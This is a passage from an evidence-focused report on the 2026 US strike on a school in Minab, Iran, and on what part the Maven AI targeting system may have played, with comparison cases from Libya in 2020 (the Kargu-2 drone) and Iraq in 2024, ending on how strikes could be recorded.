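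On 9 March Iran's state broadcaster published pictures of missile remnants that it said came from the missile "that landed on the children of Minab School". Bellingcat identified them as Tomahawk parts, and the New York Times matched a contract number on one of them to a contract for the missile, so the parts are very likely genuine. Forensic investigators ordinarily photograph each fragment where it lies, label and seal it, and log every handover. But Iran, a party to the war, had custody of these fragments, and nobody outside the country could verify where they were found. Since several Tomahawks hit the compound next door that day, a genuine fragment could easily have come from another building.

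The case against the United States is still strong without the fragments. One stray Iranian interceptor cannot account for ten missiles in 50 seconds. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed on 2 March that the US Navy had fired Tomahawks in southern Iran on the day of the strike. Two days later he showed reporters a map of US and Israeli strikes that included Minab. If US forces did not hit the school, Israel must have attacked the compound in the morning and the US must have attacked it again a few hours later. This is possible, but no evidence supports it.

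The last step is to state how confident the investigator is, separately for each claim. A fair grading of the public evidence might be:

| Claim | Confidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A guided munition hit the school directly | Almost certain | How many did |
| Tomahawks hit the IRGC compound | Almost certain | None that matters here |
| US forces hit the school | Very likely | No formal admission or launch records |
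| The weapon that hit the school was a Tomahawk | Likely | No clear footage, and fragments of uncertain origin |

US responsibility is more certain than the type of weapon, because US forces could have used a different missile.

### What officials said

On 7 March, President Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One, "From what I've seen, that was done by Iran." On 9 March he said that "Iran or somebody else" was responsible. He also suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, but Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) points out that Iran is not known to have any. The White House confirmed on 10 March that the inquiry was continuing and promised a full report.

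The next day, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that the US military had found that its own "targeting error" led to the strike. The New York Times and Reuters also reported a preliminary military finding that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon did not publish the finding, but investigators seldom blame their own side without good reason, so the leak deserves more weight than the president's denials. A US official later told the Associated Press that when the news first broke, the military already knew it had carried out strikes nearby. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) relays a stronger claim, that officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible, but Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in that version.

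Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, came closest to a public admission on 19 May. According to Shalev, he conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Anzalone says the correlation was with US strikes on nearby military sites. Shalev's version would mean that the inquiry linked a US missile to the school, while Anzalone's may mean only that the school was hit during a US attack on the base next door, which would be a much weaker admission.

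Trump did not adopt the commander's position. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that in June he cited an investigation when he said "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. This denies intent, but US forces could still have fired the missiles. Late that month he told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report, and added, "I don't think it was us."

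The UN fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September. The report drew on interviews with 73 people, satellite images and videos, and also covered Iran's repression of its own citizens, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The US government had not answered the mission's requests for information. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces struck the school and that the strike was a war crime. The evidence that US forces fired the missiles would probably also meet the higher civil standard of "more likely than not", but the mission did not have to decide that.

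Lawyers have questioned the mission's legal reasoning more than its attribution. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the war crimes analysis but accepts that the United States carried out the strike. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. As of early October, the US government had not acknowledged responsibility.

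### Whether the strike was deliberate

Three days after the strike, Al Jazeera published its investigation under a headline calling the targeting of the school likely "deliberate". That could mean that someone aimed at the building, or that they did so knowing it was a school. The evidence is good for the first claim but poor for the second.

The argument began with old satellite images, which showed the building inside the base's walls in 2013. By September 2016, new walls separated it from the base, three gates opened onto the street, and two watchtowers were gone. A sports field and murals came later. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International reached similar findings. This evidence shows that US planners could have known the building was a school, but it doesn't prove that they knew.

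Al Jazeera then argued that a missile had hit the school directly, citing a video that shows separate columns of smoke over the base and the school. The coordinates it published put the camera about 360 metres south of the school, close enough to tell the two sites apart. The collapsed roof also supports a direct hit. The UN mission agreed that the building was "the intended point of impact".

The clinic, which had opened in January 2025, was hit. Human Rights Watch found a clear impact on its roof, and Bellingcat identified it as one of the buildings hit in the closer video. Al Jazeera reported that the missiles had left it untouched, and this was the main evidence that the attackers knew about the school. Al Jazeera reasoned that anyone with maps recent enough to spare the clinic should have known about a school that had been separate for ten years. It may have missed the damage because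 it relied partly on clips posted soon after the morning strike, and the filmed hit on the clinic came in the afternoon. Since the clinic was not spared, the pattern of damage doesn't show that the attackers had up-to-date maps.

Al Jazeera also listed earlier attacks on schools, hospitals and shelters, including Israel's bombing of an Egyptian school in 1970 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. These attacks are good reasons to distrust official denials, but they are not evidence of what US planners knew about Minab. Al Jazeera suggested that the motive was to shock Iranian society, but cited no evidence for this. In the article, though not in the headline, it left open the possibility that the attackers had used an outdated database.

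The evidence for a mistake is better, though much of it comes from US officials, who would rather admit to an error than to a crime. One told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school, although an analyst had identified it as one as early as seven years before. The UN report noted that credible civil society organisations thought verification failures, including outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation. According to Reuters, the report also found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would be a different error from using outdated intelligence about the building, though planners could have made both.

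The UN mission concluded that the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. Recklessness is a lower standard than knowing that children were inside. An investigator would need the target file and the records of who reviewed it to show that the US knew. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry.

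## What part targeting software played at Minab

The target file could also show whether software helped choose the school. On 12 March 2026, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target. They named one program, the Maven Smart System, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon has published no findings that answer their question. Unnamed officials have given reporters two accounts that seem to conflict but could both be true. In March, officials blamed outdated intelligence and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In September, others said staff had trusted Maven too much.

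### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is a decision-support system that the data company Palantir builds for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting through drone footage. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Systems of this kind take in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and Maven puts them on one map. A user can pick a target on the map, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

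Only some of its parts use trained models.

| Part | Trained model? | Output | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Yes | Labels on possible targets in satellite and drone images | Check the labels |
| Language model (Anthropic's Claude at the time) | Yes | Summaries, answers to questions, patterns across many detections | Decide what to ask and what to use |
| Ranking of strike options | Unclear | Aircraft and weapons compared by time, distance and fuel | Choose one and order the strike |
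| Military target databases that feed the system | No | A record of each known site | Keep the records up to date |

Maven also suggests targets. While the US was planning the attack on Iran, Maven proposed sites, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Public descriptions do not make clear which part of the system produces these suggestions. A vision model might spot a missile launcher in a drone feed, or a language model might find a site mentioned in a document. An ordinary database search, which involves no trained model, might also list every site labelled "IRGC navy". No model was needed to find the school, because it was a fixed building with an existing record.

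People decide what to strike. Military lawyers review each proposed target, and a three-star commander usually approves it, a former senior defence official told the Post. This review can be thorough or very quick.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it was almost certainly used somewhere in the planning for Minab. Its use is very weak evidence about the cause, because Maven also supported the strikes that hit real missile sites.

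### How the school kept its military label

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. One of the Post's sources said each has a number and an agency responsible for updating it, and that the agency for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA's coding still labelled the school building as a military target when it reached Central Command, where officers used it to create the strike coordinates. Two sources told Reuters the same day that outdated targeting data might explain the attack. Early accounts differed about what the label was. One of the Post's sources said the building had been listed as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the area. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said the records still showed an IRGC facility.

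At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults.

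The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery's age alone does not explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 would have shown the school's separate walls and entrances, as well as an outdoor play area that the Post found in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Someone therefore either misread the picture or never compared it with the label.

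The Pentagon's target-development platform also included more general alerts for officers to re-verify old intelligence on Iran, three sources told CNN in July (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, The New Arab, 2026). Yuan (2026), summarizing CNN's report in Chinese for the state agency Xinhua, adds that both the old database and its replacement carried the warning. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated those that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-level targets, including the school, kept their old information. Senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", according to two of the sources.

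According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had included the school site among its recommendations for the first day of the war. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in these recommendations and that work on target lists now took minutes, down from hours in earlier conflicts.

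Two checks could still have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command asked for it. The other is a review by specialists in civilian harm, and Bloomberg's sources said that no such specialist assessed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter that draws on Bloomberg's report.

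### How the accounts compare

Albergotti (2026) made the case against blaming AI most clearly, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report of the position Pentagon officials gave on Maven in September.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Account | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
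| 11 March | The New York Times | The DIA's data was outdated, and new technology was an unlikely cause | Unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry |
| 11 March | The Washington Post | The school was on a target list, and Maven suggested targets for the campaign | More than a dozen unnamed people |
| 18 March | Albergotti | Human analysts missed the change from base to school | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
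| 7 July | CNN | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources |
| September | Bloomberg | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| September | Pentagon officials | Maven does not independently select or remove targets | Unnamed officials |

Every account of what went wrong at Minab depends on anonymous sources. Some of them may have spoken to several outlets, so six reports cannot be counted as six independent confirmations. The sources may also have had reasons to shift the blame. An intelligence officer might prefer to blame the software, while an official who promotes Maven might prefer to blame the database. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, days after the strike.

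On-the-record statements add little about the site itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was describing policy when he said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry.

Semafor's headline is stronger than its evidence. Its sources described how the US normally picks targets. Under that process, the base would have been on a list Central Command had kept for decades, and reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for a closer look at this site. He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because software can compare satellite images or search the internet for a school.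 This suggests a better tool could have prevented the strike, but it is not evidence of what the actual tool did.

Erfan's headline, by contrast, overstates AI's role. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI for anything at Minab, and the newsletter lists staff cuts and old intelligence alongside reliance on Maven. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school on an "AI-generated target list", but the New York Times' account of that assessment includes no such finding. The Decoder's statement that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day is also doubtful. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. CSIS gives a figure close to 1,000 for targets that US forces struck with Maven's help, so one figure may have turned into the other as reporters repeated it.

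The Pentagon's position is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a system can recommend a site without selecting it if "selecting" means deciding to strike. The two would conflict only if Pentagon officials denied that Maven had recommended the school, and they do not appear to have done so.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. The general sent findings to Central Command in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported.

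The Pentagon's investigation did not end that summer. On 13 July more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump told Fox News that week that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

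The US military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, but by early July nobody had ordered the third for Minab, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two stages, which establish whether the weapons hit and damaged the intended target, were finished within a week. In the third, DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source attributed the missing review to "damage control". A US official said that the independent inquiry had replaced it, and that the delay since April was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. The third stage would have given investigators more evidence, though it would not have decided who was at fault. Central Command has also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the interviews are probably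 the best evidence of what staff expected Maven to catch.

In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) criticised the plan. Representative Jason Crow had asked the Pentagon to give a release date by 26 October. The Pentagon had not announced one by 23 October, and there appears to have been no news of a release in November or early December.

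### Three alternative histories

To apply the but-for test at Minab, an investigator could reasonably compare what happened with at least three alternatives.

| Alternative | What stays the same | Would US forces have hit the school that morning? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff build the target list by hand | The outdated database and the pressure for targets | Uncertain |
| Someone corrects the database | Maven and the quick review | Almost certainly not |
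| Staff review each target slowly | Maven and the outdated database | Probably not |

The argument that Maven made no difference is that the site was already on a list. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it had not been, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. A planner who opened the same record by hand would have seen the same military label. Staff had also reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, so manual targeting would not necessarily have produced a better result.

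The argument that Maven did make a difference is that it let the US strike many more targets. CSIS estimates that the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have without the system. Without Maven, the US might have struck about 100 targets that day, and the school would have been hit only if it ranked among them. The evidence on its rank is mixed. Iran's navy was a priority of the campaign, but CNN's sources put the school among the lower-level targets. The comparison also depends on how many people the investigator assumes would have done the work without Maven. In an exercise, about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. A very large staff could perhaps have prepared the same 1,000 targets by hand, especially since planners had been collecting them for decades.

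The UN mission reported a tip about a senior Iranian commander. That tip could also have put the site on the first day's list, whether or not Maven was used.

When the missiles hit, teachers were already phoning parents to come for their children. A strike delayed until that evening would have destroyed the same building but probably killed far fewer people. So even if the US would eventually have bombed the school without Maven, the software may still have greatly affected the number of deaths.

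The effect of a corrected database is much easier to judge. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had known it was a school. The outdated record was therefore a but-for cause of the strike on the building, with or without Maven. Some people at the school might still have died, because US forces would presumably have bombed the naval compound next door anyway.

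A slower review could have found the school, which had its own website and a play area visible in public satellite images. Time was short, but if each check took half an hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in ten hours. The main reason to doubt that they would have caught the error is again that earlier reviewers missed the change. However, one analyst had noticed it in 2019, and a civilian-harm specialist would have been looking for this kind of problem.

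The slower review differs from what happened in speed and staffing, but not in software. If it would have prevented the strike, the haste was a cause. Maven made it possible to build a target list in minutes, but nobody had to approve one that quickly, so an investigator would still need to find out how much of the haste was due to Maven and how much to the leaders who demanded targets.

The NESS test gives a different answer about manual targeting. Suppose the site was both on Central Command's old list and among Maven's recommendations, and either would have been enough. If officers worked from Maven's recommendation, it was a cause under NESS, like either load on the warehouse shelf, but not under the but-for test. If they worked from the old list and Maven only displayed the site on a map, the recommendation was not a cause under either test. Bloomberg's sources seem to describe officers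 working from the recommendations, but the public evidence does not settle this.

The slogan "AI did not cause it" is reasonable as a claim about where the error at Minab came from. People maintained the database and failed to update it, and no source has reported that a model produced or changed the label. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March were discussing where the error came from, while Bloomberg's sources were discussing how staff handled it afterwards. The slogan "AI contributed" is about why the wrong label led to a strike that morning, and it is true if reliance on Maven helped the error get through. This second claim still needs more evidence than the first. It also needs careful wording, because if an ordinary database search produced the recommendation, then Maven contributed but an AI component may not have.

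### Whether staff relied on Maven too much

Researchers call excessive trust in a machine's output "automation bias". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that because of it, approval of targets "could end up just being a mere formality", as Klare reports. Because people in a hurry skip checks whether or not they trust the software, an investigator trying to establish automation bias at Minab would have to show that staff would have checked the site more carefully if the recommendation had come from a person.

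The fall from hours to minutes does not by itself show that staff spent less time on analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such systems his staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, a ten-hour job would have included 18 minutes of analysis, so software that did all the gathering could cut the job to 18 minutes without reducing the analysis. Investigators should therefore find out how long staff spent checking this site, which no source has reported.

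Erfan describes a different kind of reliance, in which some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab, and staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software had already made it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff relied on a function that Palantir did not think it had supplied. The cause would then lie partly in training, or in how the Pentagon had described the system to its users.

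This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that alerts had warned of old data. One possibility is that the alerts were in the databases but not on the screens Maven's users saw. Another is that senior commanders saw them and went ahead, while junior staff did not know about them. A commander who read the warning and went ahead for "expediency" would have been taking a known risk, and automation bias would describe that decision poorly.

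### Records that would settle the question

Most of this uncertainty is about facts that the US military could probably look up. The most useful records would be:

- **Maven's recommendation logs.** They should show whether the school site was among the recommendations, how high it ranked, and whether a trained model or an ordinary search put it there.
- **Dated copies of the target list.** If the site was already due for a first-day strike before anyone loaded the list into Maven, the case that the software made no difference becomes much stronger.
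- **Versions of the database record.** These would show the label and images attached to the site on 28 February, who last reviewed it, and whether the newer database had anything different.
- **Time spent on review.** A record of when each reviewer opened and approved the file would show whether anyone spent long enough on it to notice a playground.
- **Warning displays.** Investigators need to know who saw which alert, whether it named Minab or covered Iranian targets in general, and who dismissed it.
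- **Rejected recommendations.** If staff turned down 150 of 1,000 recommendations, they were exercising some judgement. If they turned down none, the review was probably a formality.

No public source describes how much of this Maven stores, although a program in which users pick targets and order strikes presumably keeps some record of what they did. Investigators would still need interviews, because a log can show that an alert was on a screen but not that anyone read it. The general who led the inquiry may already have this material. Congress could also ask for it at a hearing like the one Human Rights Watch called for in March, on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants and what part AI plays in choosing targets.

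### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

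Erfan treats the update as close to an admission, because it fixes the gap that investigators described. The update is good evidence that such a check was feasible and that the people who run Maven thought it was worth having, but poor evidence that the lack of one caused the strike. Organisations often add every precaution they can think of after a disaster, including some that would have made no difference. US federal courts do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them, but may consider them as evidence that a precaution was possible.

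The changes also don't show that more AI will prevent the next mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia written for Airwars, found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm. The new version still cannot correct the military's official databases, so a wrong label will stay until a person changes it. The new flags will help only if someone acts on them, and CNN's sources say commanders went ahead in February despite the warnings they already had.

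## Libya in 2020 and Iraq in 2024, where the use of AI could not be confirmed

The US military almost certainly used Maven in planning the Minab strike, so people disagree about what difference it made. In two earlier cases, no public evidence shows whether AI played any part. In Libya in 2020, one side had a drone whose maker advertised that it could recognise targets, but nobody has established whether it attacked on its own or killed anyone. In Iraq in 2024, the US military accepted that it had killed a civilian, but gave two different answers about whether AI had helped to choose the target.

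### What the UN experts wrote about the Kargu-2

The Libyan claim comes from two paragraphs in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The experts wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The experts added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

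The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and no number of drones. It does not distinguish convoys hit by ordinary armed drones from any hit by the Kargu-2. "Programmed to attack" describes how someone had set up the weapons, and a drone set up that way could still have attacked on an operator's command. A footnote to the whole section lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank publications, the experts' own analysis and social media commentary, but does not indicate which supports the sentence about autonomy. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic.

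The experts' job explains much of their silence about Kargu-2 victims. To find a breach of the embargo, they needed to show only that the weapon was in Libya and that Turkey had supplied it. They recorded the transfer as identified on 27 May 2020. They gave much more detail about attacks on civilians, reporting, for example, that 17 died in Qasr Bin Ghashir at about 10 p.m. on 3 June 2020. They had no similar reason to count dead soldiers, so their silence is only weak evidence that the Kargu-2 had no victims.

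### How the report turned into a first killing

UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with first reporting the passage. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a historic first. Neither a death nor an autonomous attack had been confirmed, but headlines often left out one or both of these uncertainties.

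Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by reporting the attack on soldiers as fact, but added that it was unclear whether any had died. Connecticut Public (2021) ran an NPR story under a headline about a first battlefield killing, although the story noted that the UN report did not explicitly describe one. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) presented the drone's autonomy as uncertain. DroneXL's headline, *First person killed by Turkish killer drone*, presented the death as fact.

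Some accounts changed the UN report in subtler ways. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for regulation, quoted the UN sentence but replaced the armed drones with an ellipsis, which left the autonomous weapons as the only attackers. Even a careful article in The Verge, reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the UN report those casualties were air defence systems. News stories also dated the attack to March 2020, when the offensive began, but the UN experts placed the attacks on convoys later and gave no date.

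STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded that autonomous attack was technically possible but denied that Turkey used it. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he added that people also control the flight to the target. But Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the drones flew to the area autonomously and that operators there then decided whether to strike.

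All of them had reasons to deny an autonomous attack. The military sources also confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times. This confirmation is more credible because it supports the finding that Turkey broke the embargo. STM's marketing, on the other hand, describes onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people. This is evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but an investigator can learn little from it about the settings that a crew in Libya chose.

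Analysts who read the report closely were cautious. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the report does not say for certain that anyone died. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use in the same fighting, so it would be hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. Kallenborn agreed in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously.

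An autonomous attack would not necessarily involve AI either. The UN experts also listed a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition of 1980s design, among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. "Fire, forget and find" describes the Harpy at least as well as it describes the Kargu-2, because the Harpy dives onto radar transmitters without an operator's help. It does not need a trained model to do this.

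### Evidence that a munition chose its own target

Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Videos and wreckage, which were useful at Minab, can identify the type of weapon but usually not how its crew used it. An investigator would need records that distinguish at least three ways of using such a drone.

| How the crew uses the drone | Who picks the target | What a full log should contain |
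|---|---|---|
| An operator steers it into a truck | The operator | Steering commands until impact |
| An operator marks a truck and the drone follows it | The operator | A command that marks the truck, then automatic tracking |
| An operator sends it to an area to attack whatever it recognises | The drone's software | A search area, then a detection and a dive with no command in between |

The best evidence would be the log from the operator's control station. The drone's own memory would be almost as good, but would probably survive only if the warhead failed to explode. The software version matters too, because STM could have sold drones with the autonomous function switched off.

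A recording of the radio link could also help show whether the operator or the software chose the target. Suppose jamming cut the link five minutes before a drone hit a moving truck. The operator could not have steered the drone at the end, but might have marked the truck before losing contact. If the truck drove into view only after the link failed, the software must have picked it. An investigator would still have to match the time and place of the attack to a particular body before concluding that the drone had killed someone. No evidence of this kind from Libya appears to be public.

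### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The evidence from Iraq has the opposite gap. After a drone attack killed three US service members in Jordan on 28 January 2024, US aircraft retaliated on the night of 2 February. They hit more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria with over 125 munitions, according to official statements collected by Airwars.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that machine learning had helped to narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes. The algorithms came from Project Maven and searched images for possible threats. Moore stressed that the algorithms did not verify targets and that a person checked every step that involved AI.

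One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military took most of a year to accept a death there. CJTF-OIR (2024), the US-led task force against Islamic State, was still reviewing the case in May. On 31 December the task force accepted in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, but that count covered both al-Qaim and a place in Syria. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then listed one man killed at al-Qaim and did not mention the Syrian site or account for the second death.

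The Pentagon did not publish the man's name. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi. Its researchers traced his family online and obtained a condolence letter the Pentagon had sent his brother in January 2025. The letter names al-Rawi, and the annual report also mentions contact with the victim's family, so the identification is very strong.

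His civilian status was less clear at first. A Facebook post had listed him among the dead of a militia brigade, so Airwars originally counted him only in its maximum estimate of civilian deaths. The US military accepted that he was a civilian, which is good evidence because it had an obvious interest in calling him a fighter. It based this conclusion on aerial footage, intelligence, public reports and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry, but did not interview witnesses or visit the site.

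### "No indication" and "no way of knowing"

The journalists asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said that the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

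There can be both "no indication" that AI was used and "no way of knowing" whether it was. A doctor who has not ordered a blood test, for example, may have no indication that a patient took a drug and no way of knowing. But if Central Command could not have found out whether AI was used, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

Failure to find traces of AI use is evidence that AI was not used only to the extent that the search would have found traces if it had been. Suppose an investigator starts with confidence *p* that AI was used, and a review had a chance *d* of finding a trace if it was. If the review finds nothing, and such reviews never find false traces, the investigator's confidence should fall to *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

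| Chance that the review would have found a trace | New confidence, starting from 50% | New confidence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

Moore's interview makes AI involvement in al-Rawi's death likely but does not establish it. Her figure of more than 85 strikes matches the military's own count of targets that night, so she probably meant the whole operation, which included al-Qaim. However, Bloomberg paraphrased the statement about the 85 strikes and did not quote it. A model can also help narrow down a list of targets without flagging every site on it. An unnamed US official said that aircraft hit a few targets that appeared only after the mission had begun, and the car could have been one of them.

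In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, inferred from the "no way of knowing" reply that the military does not keep a record of its targeting assessments. Airwars took the reply to mean that the military cannot tell whether any specific strike used AI, which goes a little further than the quoted words. A more charitable reading is that the spokesperson did not know which strikes Moore had in mind. But if the investigators had traced where this target came from, Central Command could have answered without Moore's list.

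Proof that Maven flagged the site would not show that it contributed to the death, because the target may have been a real military one and the mistake may have been about who was nearby. Central Command said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain, which is a good reason to examine its output for al-Qaim but not evidence that the output was wrong.

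### Why casualty assessments leave out the software

A US civilian harm assessment starts with a report that civilians were hurt. According to the Department of Defense, staff need the date, time and place, and some indication both of injury or damage and that US forces were responsible. They then look for a US operation that matches. These steps don't depend on how the target was chosen. A model may have labelled an image days earlier in another office, and the strike log may contain only the resulting coordinates.

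Assessors are also supposed to document the causes of the harm, and they sometimes do. Three weeks after al-Rawi's death, an accident at a US weapons range in Syria killed one child and injured two others. The assessment attributed the accident to how the range was run and recommended a fence. A wrong label in a targeting program is harder to see from the scene than a missing fence. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Commanders can order a separate investigation of questions an assessment does not cover, but it would need records kept from the start.

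### A minimum record for each strike

A short record would have answered the journalists' question. The entries below are invented.

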